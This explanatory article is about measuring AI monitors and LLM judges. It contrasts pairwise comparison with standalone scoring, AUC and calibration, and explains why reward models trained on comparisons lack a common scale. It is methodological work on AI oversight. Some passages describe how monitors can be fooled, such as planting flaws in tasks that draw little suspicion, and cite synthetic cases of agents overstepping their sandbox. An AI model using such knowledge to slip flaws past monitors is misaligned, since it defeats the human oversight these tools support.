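# Pairwise comparison and standalone scoring in AI monitors: when one predicts the other

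## What is the difference between picking the worse of two outputs and flagging one on its own?

An AI monitor is a model or classifier that reads another AI system's output, such as a code change, a chat reply or a log of actions, and scores how faulty or suspicious it looks. If the score passes a set threshold, the monitor flags the output so that a person can review it or the system can block it. Many monitors are judges, which are language models prompted to evaluate text. A judge becomes a monitor when its verdicts decide what gets flagged. Researchers test judges in two broad ways. They can give the judge a bad output and a good one and check whether it ranks the bad one as worse, or they can give it outputs one at a time and count the bad ones it catches and the good ones it flags by mistake. Much of the published evidence comes from tests that compare two outputs, but a deployed monitor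 only judges outputs one at a time.

A function that copies a user's message into a fixed block of memory should first check that the message fits. Suppose someone has removed that check, so a long message overwrites adjacent memory. A judge shown the correct and flawed versions together can easily spot the missing check, because it is the only difference between them. If the judge sees only the flawed version, as one of several hundred code changes that day, it has to notice that the check is absent, work out whether another part of the program does it instead, and decide whether this function deserves more suspicion than the ordinary code around it.

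### The basic measures

A standalone score is given to one item with no alternative in view, such as 72 out of 100 for the flawed function. A side-by-side comparison looks at two items together and produces a preference but no score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) has a prompt for each. One asks the model to rate the quality of a response with a whole number from 0 to 100, and the other asks it to decide which of two responses to the same question is better.

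A matched pair is a bad item and a good item that share a prompt, task or source and differ mainly in the flaw, like the two versions of the copying function. Matched-pair accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order, with ties counted as half. A judge that orders seven of ten pairs correctly, ties two and reverses one scores 80%.

A monitor that flags single items is judged by different measures. Suppose 1,000 code changes arrive in a week and 20 of them contain a serious flaw. The base rate, meaning the share of all items that are bad, is 2%. With the threshold at 70, the monitor flags 15 of the 20 bad changes and 49 of the 980 good ones. Its detection rate is 75% and its false alarm rate is 5%, and together these two rates are its operating point at that threshold. At a threshold of 85, the same monitor might flag 10 bad changes and 10 good ones, for an operating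 point of 50% and about 1%. Even with a 5% false alarm rate, most of the flags (49 of 64) fall on good code, which is a serious problem when time for human review is limited.

Plain accuracy hides all this, since a monitor that never flags anything is correct on 98% of these changes. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), which introduced PrimeVul, a benchmark of vulnerable functions and their fixes, reports a model that missed 81.77% of the vulnerable functions despite its seemingly respectable accuracy.

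AUC, the area under the ROC curve, summarises a monitor's performance across all thresholds. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. AUC equals the chance that a random bad item scores higher than a random good one, both drawn from the whole pool, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.9 means the bad item scores higher in nine out of ten such draws.

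Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested a case very close to that of the copying function. They took vulnerable functions and the versions that followed a security fix, and had models judge each function on its own as vulnerable or not vulnerable. On 1,000 pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 got both verdicts right in 17.7% of pairs and both wrong in 1.9%. In the rest it gave the two versions the same verdict, flagging both in 53.3% of pairs and clearing both in 27.1%. So when its verdicts differed, they were right about nine times in ten. As a monitor, though, it detected 71% of the vulnerable functions but also flagged 55% of the fixed ones, a false alarm rate no team would accept. Of the 68 models in the study, 64 gave both versions the same verdict more often than they would have if the verdicts were independent. Cichoń and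 Dmitruk conclude that the text common to both versions determines the verdict.

### Three ways of testing on pairs

"Accuracy on pairs" can refer to any of three procedures, and papers do not always make it obvious which one they used.

In the simplest form of pairwise comparison, the judge sees both items at once. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 such pairs for programming tasks. In the code-generation part, each pair holds one program that passes all the unit tests for a problem and one that fails at least one of them, and the judge has to pick the correct program. Swapping the order of the two programs changed accuracy by up to 14%. This error cannot arise in standalone scoring because there is no first and second position.

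The second procedure scores each item alone and compares the scores afterwards, so this kind of pair test at least uses standalone scores, as a monitor does. It also produces ties. When Jiang and colleagues had judges rate each program from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs were tied. Qwen3-14B put 45.5% of pairs in the right order, reversed 7.6% and tied 46.9%. Counting every tie as a failure makes the model look very poor, but counting each as half correct gives a matched-pair accuracy of about 69%, not far below the 72% it reached on code generation when it saw both programs.

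The third procedure draws a bad item and a good item at random from the whole pool and compares their standalone scores. Over many draws, this gives the AUC. Each comparison uses the same arithmetic as in the second procedure, but the flawed copying function may now be compared with a correct payroll script, so the score has to mean the same thing for both.

Benchmarks do not always keep comparison and standalone scoring separate. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested language-model judges both with all four candidate answers in view and with each answer rated alone from 1 to 10, then reported the better result for each model. That is fair if the purpose is to show each model at its best, but the headline number doesn't show whether the judge can score answers in isolation. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses a prompt that shows the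 model several solutions, tells it to compare them, and collects a rating from 1 to 10 for each. These are not standalone scores, since a solution might well receive a different rating if shown with different solutions. Studies can also use the same data for different tests. *TREAT* (2025) put both versions of a PrimeVul function in one prompt, whereas Cichoń and Dmitruk presented PrimeVul functions singly, so their results do not measure the same ability.

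### Four things a score can get right

Higher scores mean more suspicion. At minimum, a score should rank the two items in each matched pair correctly. It may also rank items correctly across the whole pool, support a threshold whose false alarm rate stays the same when the items change, or be a calibrated probability. Five invented code changes are enough to show that a score can rank every pair correctly without ranking the whole pool correctly.

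| Item | Task | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message copying, length check missing | bad | 40 |
| 2 | Message copying, length check present | good | 30 |
| 3 | Password storage, password written to a log | bad | 90 |
| 4 | Password storage, correct version | good | 80 |
| 5 | Password storage, another correct version | good | 70 |

Item 1 outscores item 2, and item 3 outscores both 4 and 5, so matched-pair accuracy is 100%. Across the whole pool, the bad item scores higher in only four of the six possible pairings of a bad item with a good one, because the missing length check, at 40, scores below two good pieces of password code. The AUC is therefore 0.67. A threshold of 85 flags one of the two bad items with no false alarms. Flagging the other requires a threshold of 40 or below, which also flags at least two of the three good items.

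The problem in the table is that anything to do with passwords scores 50 points higher. A prompt offset is an amount added to every score under one prompt or task. It doesn't change the order of scores within the task, so no test on matched pairs can detect it. If the 50 points are subtracted from the password scores, a threshold of 35 perfectly separates good outputs from bad ones.

Real data contain similar cues. Security fixes usually add code, and Cichoń and Dmitruk found that the fixed function was the longer one in 87.5% of their pairs. A rule that calls the shorter function vulnerable would therefore do very well on matched pairs. But a standalone score that rated shorter functions as more suspicious would mostly sort a whole code base by function size. To remove this cue, the same study looked at pairs of nearly equal length. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's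 internal activations, ranked the vulnerable function above its fix in 78% of these pairs for the median model. This was much better than the models' own verdicts, but Cichoń and Dmitruk point out that ranking is the easier task, since it needs "a direction that moves with the patch and no threshold". They report no absolute accuracy for the probe, so its operating point is unknown.

Threshold transfer, the third property, requires more than correct ordering. Suppose that on web code all the good changes score between 10 and 40 and all the bad ones between 60 and 80, so the team sets its threshold at 50. On database code, every score runs 20 points higher. The monitor still scores every bad database change above every good one, for an AUC of 1, but the good changes now score between 30 and 60. If they are spread evenly over that range, a third of them trigger false alarms.

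Scores are calibrated as probabilities if a share *p* of the items scored *p* are in fact bad. For example, about 60 of 200 changes scored 0.3 should turn out to have a flaw. Some monitor prompts include this requirement explicitly. In *Back to Basics* (2026), the monitor reads a transcript of an agent's work and returns a suspicion score from 0 to 100. According to the prompt, the score can be interpreted as the probability that the agent behaved inappropriately, with 50 meaning the monitor has no idea. Only a check against known outcomes can establish whether the scores meet this requirement.

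Calibration also depends on the base rate. Tests on pairs are a poor guide to calibration because half their items are bad by construction. A well-calibrated score of 0.5 on such a test is no evidence either way. In a stream where 2% of changes are bad, an item with that score has a 2% chance of being bad, if good and bad items each keep the same distribution of scores as in the test.

A score can have one of the four properties without having all the earlier ones. Random scores have a steady false alarm rate, and a monitor that assigns 0.02 to every change in a stream with a 2% base rate is calibrated, but neither helps separate bad changes from good ones. A steady false alarm rate and calibration are useful only in a score that already orders the pool reasonably well.

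### Why researchers test on pairs, and why a deployed monitor cannot

Pairwise labels are easier to collect than scores. Two people may give the same answer a 6 and an 8 and still agree immediately on which of two answers is better, so they don't need to settle on a scale. Developers collect much of the data for reward models, which score responses to provide a training signal for other models, this way. In the usual procedure, described in *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), labellers see a prompt with some candidate answers, most often two, and choose between them. The standard training objective then rewards the model for scoring the chosen answer above the rejected one. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), this objective constrains only the difference between the scores and "does not require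 absolute scores".

Benchmarks were also built on pairs. Each item in RewardBench consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Some items pair correct and buggy versions of programs, in six languages. The reward model scores each answer independently and gets the item right if the chosen answer scores higher, so random guessing earns 50%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists several other benchmarks that use pairs, including RMB, JudgeBench and PPE. RewardBench 2 sets one correct answer against three wrong ones in most of its domains, but it still only compares answers to the same prompt.

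Besides being convenient, matched pairs are in one respect a stricter test than a mixed pool, because a detector can't succeed by judging topic alone. A detector that flags every function that handles memory can look competent on a mixed set, but it will also flag the repaired version of a vulnerable function. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) adopts a paired measure for this reason, since measures on individual functions do not capture whether a model can tell a vulnerable function from its patched counterpart. A pair counts as correct only if the model flags the vulnerable function and clears the patched one, so the measure tests the model's verdict on each function as well as its ranking of the two.

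In deployment, a monitor usually has no clean version of an output to compare it with. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the automated reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which by October 2025 handled more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed code changes) a day. Each pull request arrives without a clean version of itself. The previous code is available, but it can't serve as one because it lacks the feature the change is meant to add. If someone already had a version known to be correct, they would merge that instead.

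The reviewer also has to decide whether a finding is worth a developer's attention. Trębacz and colleagues calculate the value of a finding as the probability that it is correct times the harm it prevents, minus the effort of checking it, minus the probability that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. For example, if a correct finding saves 60 minutes, checking any finding takes 5 minutes, and a false one wastes another 10, a comment is worth posting only if its chance of being right exceeds about 21%. Knowing only that this change is worse than some other change does not give the reviewer that probability.

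The figures for a deployed judge of single items therefore look quite different from a score on pairs. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies requests from Codex to act outside its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it normally works. The reviewing agent approved 99.1% of such requests in real internal traffic and denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent oversteps its task. These figures come close to an operating point, with a detection rate of about 90% and a false alarm rate of roughly 1%. But they come from two different sets of items, so the detection rate on real overstepping could be higher or lower.

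## When does accuracy on pairs equal accuracy on single items?

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) averages a monitor's performance on single items over all thresholds, and it equals the monitor's accuracy on random pairs. This equality holds for any set of scores, but it doesn't extend to matched pairs. Even accuracy on random pairs doesn't determine how well the monitor performs at the single threshold a team has to use.

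### Why the area under the curve is an accuracy on pairs

S⁺ is the score of a random bad item, and S⁻ is the score of a random good one. A threshold *t* has a detection rate of P(S⁺ > *t*) and a false alarm rate of P(S⁻ > *t*). The area under the ROC curve is the detection rate averaged evenly over all false alarm rates from 0 to 1.

One way to choose a false alarm rate evenly is to pick a good item at random and put the threshold at its score. The item has a 1% chance of being in the top 1% of good items, a 30% chance of being in the top 30%, and so on. The detection rate at that threshold is the chance that a random bad item outscores this particular good one. Averaged over all the good items, that is P(S⁺ > S⁻). If good and bad items tie, lowering the threshold past their common score flags them all at once, so the curve runs diagonally across a rectangle and half the rectangle lies under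 it. Each tied pair therefore counts as half:

AUC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give an example in which one reader rated brain scans of 109 patients, one at a time, from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Fifty-eight of the patients were healthy and 51 were not, which makes 2,958 possible pairs of one healthy and one unhealthy patient. Comparing the separate ratings puts 2,487 of these pairs in the right order, reverses 161 and ties 310. If each tie counts as half correct, the accuracy on pairs is 0.893, which equals the area under the ROC curve when straight lines join its points.

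The same ratings show that the AUC is a poor guide to performance at any one threshold. Flagging only the scans rated 5 would have caught 65% of the abnormal ones with a false alarm rate of 3%. Flagging the 4s as well would have caught 86%, but with a false alarm rate of 22%. A smooth curve fitted to the ratings had a larger area, 0.911, and Hanley and McNeil attribute the difference to the small number of rating categories. Rating code from 1 to 5 lowers a judge's measured AUC for the same reason.

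### The forced-choice formula and its assumptions

Psychologists knew this result from signal detection theory, the study of how observers tell a faint signal from noise. In a yes-no task, the observer says whether a single stimulus contains the signal, and in a two-alternative forced-choice task, the observer says which of two stimuli contains it. *Triangles in ROC space* (Macmillan and Creelman, 1996) credits David Green with the 1964 proof that the area under the yes-no ROC curve equals an unbiased observer's proportion correct in the forced-choice task. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the score distributions.

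A simple formula follows if both distributions are normal with the same spread. Let the standard deviation be 1 and let the bad items score *d′* higher on average. The difference between two independent scores then has mean *d′* and standard deviation √2, so

forced-choice accuracy = Φ(*d′*/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. With *d′* = 2 this comes to 92%. Now give the same observer single items, half of them bad, and the best possible threshold, midway between the two means. Accuracy drops to Φ(*d′*/2), or 84%, since each decision now rests on one noisy score and not on two. If the threshold has to keep false alarms to 1%, the detection rate is only 37%. So 92% on pairs doesn't mean 92% on single items, even when every assumption holds.

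The identity requires the two items to be independent random draws from the same pool that the monitor will face. Each must get the same score, apart from noise, whether it appears alone or beside the other. The observer must choose the higher-scoring item and have no preference for the first or second position. Unlike the identity, the formula with Φ also requires normal distributions of equal spread.

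A judge making side-by-side comparisons can violate the middle two conditions, for instance through the order effects that Jiang and colleagues found. When researchers score each item on its own and then compare the scores, both conditions hold automatically, and only the choice of pairs still matters.

### What matched pairs cancel out

Suppose that each item's score is a sum of three parts:

score = *a* + *δ* (if the item is bad) + *e*

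The item effect *a* is how suspicious the task looks even without a flaw. It might be high for code that handles passwords and low for a change to a help page. The flaw adds *δ*. The noise *e* covers everything particular to one version, including randomness in the judge. We assume that *a* and *e* are independent and normal, with standard deviations σₐ and σₑ, and that flaws are equally common in all tasks.

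The two items in a matched pair have the same *a*, which disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference has mean *δ* and variance 2σₑ². In a random pair the two item effects differ, and they add 2σₐ² to the variance. This gives

matched-pair accuracy = Φ(*δ* / (√2 σₑ))

AUC = Φ(*δ* / √(2(σₐ² + σₑ²)))

With *δ* = 1, σₑ = 0.5 and σₐ = 1, matched-pair accuracy is Φ(1.41), or 92%, while the AUC is Φ(0.63), or about 0.74. A false alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean of the good items. One standard deviation in the pool is √1.25, or 1.12, so the threshold is 2.60. Bad items average 1, so this monitor would catch only about 8% of them, or one or two in a week with 20 flawed changes.

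The next table keeps *δ* and σₑ fixed and varies only the item effects.

| σₐ | Matched-pair accuracy | AUC | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0.92 | 37% |
| 0.25 | 92% | 0.90 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 0.84 | 18% |
| 1 | 92% | 0.74 | 8% |
| 2 | 92% | 0.63 | 3% |

As σₐ approaches zero, the AUC rises toward the matched-pair accuracy, and the two are equal when there are no item effects. Larger item effects reduce the detection rate more than the AUC. Between the first row and the fourth, the AUC falls by about a fifth and the detection rate falls by four fifths.

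A less noisy judge would not solve the problem. Suppose a team averages so many ratings of each item that σₑ falls to zero. Matched-pair accuracy rises to 100%, because the flaw is now the only difference between the two versions. But with σₐ still at 1, the AUC rises only from 0.74 to 0.76, and detection at a 1% false-alarm rate rises only from 8% to 9%. If the team tracked progress on matched pairs, it would think it had a perfect monitor. Reward models are especially prone to this problem because training on comparisons leaves their prompt offsets, which are item effects, largely unconstrained.

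The model's assumptions are convenient, but the underlying point doesn't depend on them. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pairs behind an AUC into those from the same problem and those from different problems:

AUC = λ × (AUC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between problems)

Here λ is the share of all bad–good pairs in which both items belong to the same problem. In the earlier example of five code changes, three of the six pairs were within a task, and all three were in the right order. Only one of the other three was, so the AUC is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓, or 0.67. λ is much smaller in larger benchmarks. A set of 1,000 matched pairs, each from a different task, contains a million bad–good pairs, of which only 1,000 are matched, so λ is 0.1%. Matched-pair accuracy then has almost no direct influence on the AUC, and a monitor can do well within every task and still rank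 the pooled items badly. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) makes the same point about clusters of data, where inconsistent ranking between clusters can lower the overall AUC even if each cluster looks fine on its own.

### When matched pairs look worse than the pool

Accuracy on matched pairs can also understate AUC. A real pool usually contains many good changes that no monitor would suspect, such as corrected spelling in a help page. Suppose half of the good changes are like this and always score below every bad one. Against the other half, the monitor scores the bad change higher only 60% of the time. Its AUC is 0.80, but its accuracy on matched pairs built from the difficult half would be 60%, because matching has removed the easy comparisons.

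Tasks can also differ in how often they go wrong. Imagine 10,000 code changes, of which 1,000 handle memory. Of those, 150 have a flaw, compared with 50 of the other 9,000. A monitor that scores changes only by topic, giving every memory change the same high score and every other change the same low score, has an AUC of 0.83. Flagging all the memory changes catches 75% of the flaws with a false alarm rate of 8.7%. On matched pairs, this monitor gives both changes the same score, so its accuracy is exactly 50%.

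Bulut found a real case in research that uses a language model's internal activations to predict early whether an attempt at a mathematics problem will succeed. The data contained 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. A probe using the activations at the first four tokens reached an AUC of 0.849 when attempts at all the problems were pooled, close to a published result of 0.84. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures to compare, the same probe scored 0.496, no better than chance. The probe mostly distinguished hard problems from easy ones and detected almost nothing about how a particular attempt was going.

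Another of Bulut's tests used no activations. It scored each of 192,315 attempts by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, and reached an AUC of 0.873. Yet its accuracy was zero on pairs of one successful and one failed attempt at the same problem, because the failed attempt always gets the higher score. If three of four attempts succeed, for example, each successful attempt scores 2/3 and the failed one scores 3/3.

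Whether a monitor should get credit for using the topic depends on where the flaws come from. If they are honest mistakes, and memory code continues to have more of them than other code, the topic is useful evidence and matched pairs understate what the monitor can do. If someone is planting flaws, they can choose the tasks that attract the least suspicion. The topic then stops helping or misleads the monitor, and the ability to find the flaw itself matters much more.

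The choice of comparison cases can change a model's measured accuracy. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, using data on 4,377 women, 163 of whom developed breast cancer within ten years. On the full group, a standard risk model had a C-index (the counterpart of AUC for events over time) of 0.65. When the researchers kept all 163 cases but sampled only one woman without cancer for each, the C-index fell to 0.61. The bias was larger when they matched the women on part of the predicted risk. Matching also reduced the apparent benefit of adding genetic information to the model, from 10 points in the full group to 4.

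These comparisons ran across the whole sample, not only within matched pairs, so they isolate the effect of selecting the good items. The researchers corrected for that effect by weighting each woman by the inverse of her chance of selection, which brought the C-index back to 0.65. People who test AI monitors on constructed pairs can rarely do the same, because they usually have no list of the full stream from which to work out how likely each good item was to enter the test.

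Researchers can report both figures. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026), a study of models that tell correct from incorrect repetitions of physical exercises, computes AUC both across people and within each person, and notes that neither is always the right measure for deployment. The within-person measure had to exclude nine of the 60 combinations of person and exercise because they lacked either correct or incorrect repetitions. A within-task measure for code would likewise exclude every task in which no one had made a mistake, even though a monitor can still raise false alarms on those tasks.

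### Equal AUC, different detection

Even an AUC computed on the right pool may be a poor guide to performance at a strict threshold. For example, three monitors could each have an AUC of 0.80 but different score distributions. Monitor A scores 60% of bad items above every good item and separates the rest from good items no better than chance. Monitor B scores 60% of good items below every bad item and separates the rest from bad items no better than chance. Monitor C's scores are normally distributed, with equal spread for good and bad items.

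| Monitor | AUC | Detection at 1% false alarms | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: certain about some bad items | 0.80 | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| B: certain about some good items | 0.80 | 2.5% | 25% | 100% |
| C: normal scores | 0.80 | 13% | 46% | 88% |

Monitor A is far better if people can review only a few flags. Monitor B is useful for clearing items that need no further attention, and it overtakes A once the false alarm rate passes about 29%. Crossings like this are common. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) cites a comparison of classifiers on ten datasets, where one classifier was best at every threshold on only one dataset.

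Partial AUC deals with this by measuring the area only over the false alarm rates that matter. Dividing that area by the width of the range gives an average detection rate. Between 0 and 1% false alarms, that average is about 60% for monitor A and 1.3% for monitor B. The result depends on the range, so researchers should choose the range before they see the scores. Partial AUC also requires many good items. With only 100, one false alarm is already a rate of 1%, so a single odd score can change the result.

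Hand had a more basic objection to AUC as a measure of classification. Suppose a missed bad item costs *c* and a false alarm costs 1 − *c*. For each value of *c*, some threshold minimises the total cost. Hand showed that ranking monitors by AUC amounts to averaging this minimum cost over many thresholds, weighted by how often the monitor's own scores fall at each one. Each threshold corresponds to a value of *c*, so monitors with different scores can give different weights to the same costs. One monitor's AUC may put most weight on situations where a miss is far worse than a false alarm, and another's on situations where they are about equally bad. But how bad a miss is should depend on the problem, not the monitor. Hand's alternative, the H measure, applies the same distribution of costs to every classifier.

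In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied that the ranking interpretation is unaffected, since the chance that a random bad item outscores a random good one means the same for every model. They also defended AUC as a measure of classification. Hand had assumed that users always find the best threshold, which they often don't. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly chosen item, and all values of *c* are equally likely, expected loss falls linearly as AUC rises, with no model-dependent weights. When the classes are equally common and the losses for the two kinds of error are scaled to add up to 2, the expected loss is ¼ + (1 − AUC)/2, so even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of ¼, entirely because of badly placed thresholds.

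In a paper on when AUC is a suitable way to measure a classifier's performance, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) extended the criticism to cases without misclassification costs. They allowed an exception that matters for monitors: a team can investigate only a fixed share of items, as in medical screening or fraud detection, and sets the threshold to flag that share. AUC then evaluates all classifiers on the same basis, but it assumes that every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which Hand and Anagnostopoulos consider "seldom if ever appropriate". If the team knows the share in advance, they recommend counting the correct and incorrect decisions at the corresponding threshold.

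The two sides of the dispute over AUC are closer than they first appear. Flach and colleagues set the threshold at the score of a random item, which is the same as choosing at random what share of items to review, from none to all. Hand gives the average detection rate under that choice as π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC, where π is the base rate. With a base rate of 2% and an AUC of 0.9, the average is 89%. That average includes cases where a team reads half of all code changes or nearly all of them. For a team that can read only 1%, the detection rate at its own threshold matters more than the dispute over AUC.

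### Good order with wrong probabilities, and the reverse

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Any strictly increasing transformation, such as squaring scores between 0 and 1, leaves every comparison unchanged. Macmillan and Creelman compare this to drawing the score distributions on a sheet of rubber and stretching it sideways. The stretching changes the shapes of the distributions, but if each threshold moves with the sheet, the proportions on either side of it stay the same.

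Stretching a monitor's scores without changing their order breaks their calibration. Suppose half of the changes that a monitor scores 0.5 are bad, and a tenth of those it scores 0.1. Squaring turns these scores into 0.25 and 0.01. The AUC is the same, but the first group now looks half as risky as it is, and the second a tenth as risky. A team that keeps its old threshold of 0.3 will stop flagging the first group. The team can still reach the same operating points as before, but it has to find the new thresholds, and mathematical guarantees about turning a good ranking into a good classifier depend on that step.

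A change in the mix of items can also ruin calibration while barely affecting the ranking. When Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues moved from the full group of women to the sample that was half cases, the C-index fell only from 0.65 to 0.61, but the ratio of observed to predicted cancers rose from 1.69 to 18.38. The model's predictions for individual women were the same in both tests.

A monitor can be calibrated and still be unable to distinguish flawed code changes from sound ones. If it gives every change the base rate of 0.02, every pair ties, so its AUC is 0.50 and its matched-pair accuracy is 50%, and any threshold flags either everything or nothing. A monitor that uses only the topic of each change does better on single items. If it scores each change with the flaw rate for its topic, 15% for memory code and about 0.6% for everything else, it is calibrated and has an AUC of 0.83, but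 it cannot distinguish a flawed function from its corrected version because both have the same topic.

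## Why do reward models trained on comparisons lack a common scale?

A reward model gives each response a standalone score, so a team could use one as a monitor by flagging every response that scores below a threshold. (A high reward means a good response, the reverse of a suspicion score.) But training on comparisons constrains only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. A single threshold for all prompts also depends on how responses to different prompts score relative to each other, and the comparisons contain no information about that.

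### What the Bradley–Terry loss leaves open

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to turn the results of paired comparisons into scores. If r(x, y) is the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Each training example has a chosen response y₊ and a rejected one y₋, and training adjusts the scores to reduce the average of

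loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

The loss shrinks as the chosen response moves further ahead. Now add to every score an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)]

= r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The loss and every comparison within a prompt depend only on these differences, so neither changes. This holds for any function *c*, so the loss does not limit prompt offsets such as the extra 50 points for password code in the earlier example.

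The table shows how this affects a threshold, using scores for a good and a bad answer to each of two prompts, A and B. The last column adds 3 to both scores for prompt B.

| Response | Original score | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, good answer | 3 | 3 |
| Prompt A, bad answer | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt B, good answer | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Prompt B, bad answer | 0.5 | 3.5 |

With the original scores, a threshold of 2 passes both good answers and flags both bad ones. After the shift, the bad answer to prompt B passes too. No other threshold separates the good answers from the bad ones, because that bad answer now scores above the good answer to prompt A. Yet the gap within each pair is still 2 points, so both columns have a loss of 0.127 per pair and a matched-pair accuracy of 100%.

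The Bradley–Terry model produces a common scale in the setting it was designed for. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. The "players" in Chatbot Arena are 130 language models, with more than 1.7 million comparisons between them, over 26,000 per model on average. Chains of shared opponents link any two players, so the scores are fixed except for a single constant that can be added to all of them. In reward modelling, each player is a single response to a single prompt. It usually takes part in only one comparison, against another response to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons links responses to different prompts.

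A reward model still scores every response, and it uses the same network for all prompts to compute those scores from features of the text. The prompt offsets therefore depend on how the network generalises. They aren't random, but the loss doesn't correct them if they are wrong.

The lack of a common scale hardly matters for the main uses of reward models. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) lists which operations a prompt offset can affect. It has no effect on comparing two answers to one prompt, picking the best of several, or comparing two language models on the same set of prompts. It does affect keeping the top-scoring fraction of responses across many prompts and accepting every response above one threshold. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to improve a language model only needs to put responses in the right order, so any strictly increasing transformation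 of the true reward will do. A monitor with a fixed threshold also depends on the score values themselves.

Benchmarks can hide the lack of a common scale even when they report an AUC. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts, with each response labelled correct or incorrect. Before computing the AUC, it rescales the scores for each prompt so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. This removes every prompt offset. In the example above, the rescaled scores have an AUC of 1 in both columns, but the raw scores in the last column have an AUC of 0.75.

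### Training on ratings

Suppose labellers had rated the four answers 3, 1, 2.5 and 0.5, and the model had learned to predict these ratings by minimising the squared error. The original scores have an error of zero. After the shift, both answers to prompt B are off by 3 points, so the average squared error over the four answers rises to 4.5, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss does not change.

The penalty can be separated from the rest of the loss. For *n* responses to one prompt, let eⱼ be the score of response *j* minus its rating, and let a bar denote the average over the *n* responses. Then

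(1/n) Σ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

where r̄ is the average score and h̄ the average rating. The first term on the right measures how well the model reproduces the differences between answers to the same prompt, and adding a constant to all the scores leaves it unchanged. The second term measures whether the prompt as a whole sits at the right height.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to test what the second term contributes. They trained three versions of a reward model on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The first version used the full loss, with the correct average rating for each prompt. The second replaced each prompt's average with that of another prompt, chosen by shuffling. The third dropped the second term, so its loss, like a Bradley–Terry model's, did not depend on the prompt offsets. All three versions used the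 same 5,239 prompts with four answers each, the same starting weights and the same order of training data. The researchers repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

To test the models, they pooled 4,492 answers to 1,123 new prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores, and computed the average human rating of the kept set. They also measured accuracy on pairs of answers to the same prompt. These are the results for the larger of two model sizes, with 1.7 billion parameters:

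| Training target | Accuracy within prompts | Average rating of the kept 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt averages | 0.753 | 3.345 |
| Shuffled prompt averages | 0.747 | 3.234 |
| No prompt averages | 0.761 | 3.226 |
| Random selection | – | 2.850 |

The model without prompt averages ranked answers to the same prompt most accurately but selected the worst set. On a scale from 0 to 4, its selection averaged 0.118 points below that of the model with correct averages (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160), and it was lower with all five seeds. The best of these models improved on random selection by only about half a point, so leaving out the prompt averages lost about a quarter of the gain. With the smaller model (0.6 billion parameters), leaving them out also gave the highest accuracy within prompts (0.742 against 0.734) and a selection 0.095 points worse.

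The shuffled averages serve as a control by giving the model the wrong target for each prompt's average score. Selection was then no better than with no target at 1.7 billion parameters, and slightly worse at 0.6 billion. So the gain came from correct information about the prompts, not from adding a second term to the loss.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained actual Bradley–Terry models on 6,667 preference pairs from a successor dataset, HelpSteer2. At 1.7 billion parameters, regression with correct averages selected a set 0.180 points better than Bradley–Terry did. Its advantage at picking the best of four answers to one prompt was only 0.016 points, with an interval that included zero. The two models were about equally good at the task that reward-model benchmarks test, but the Bradley–Terry model improved on random selection from the pool only about half as much as the regression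 model did.

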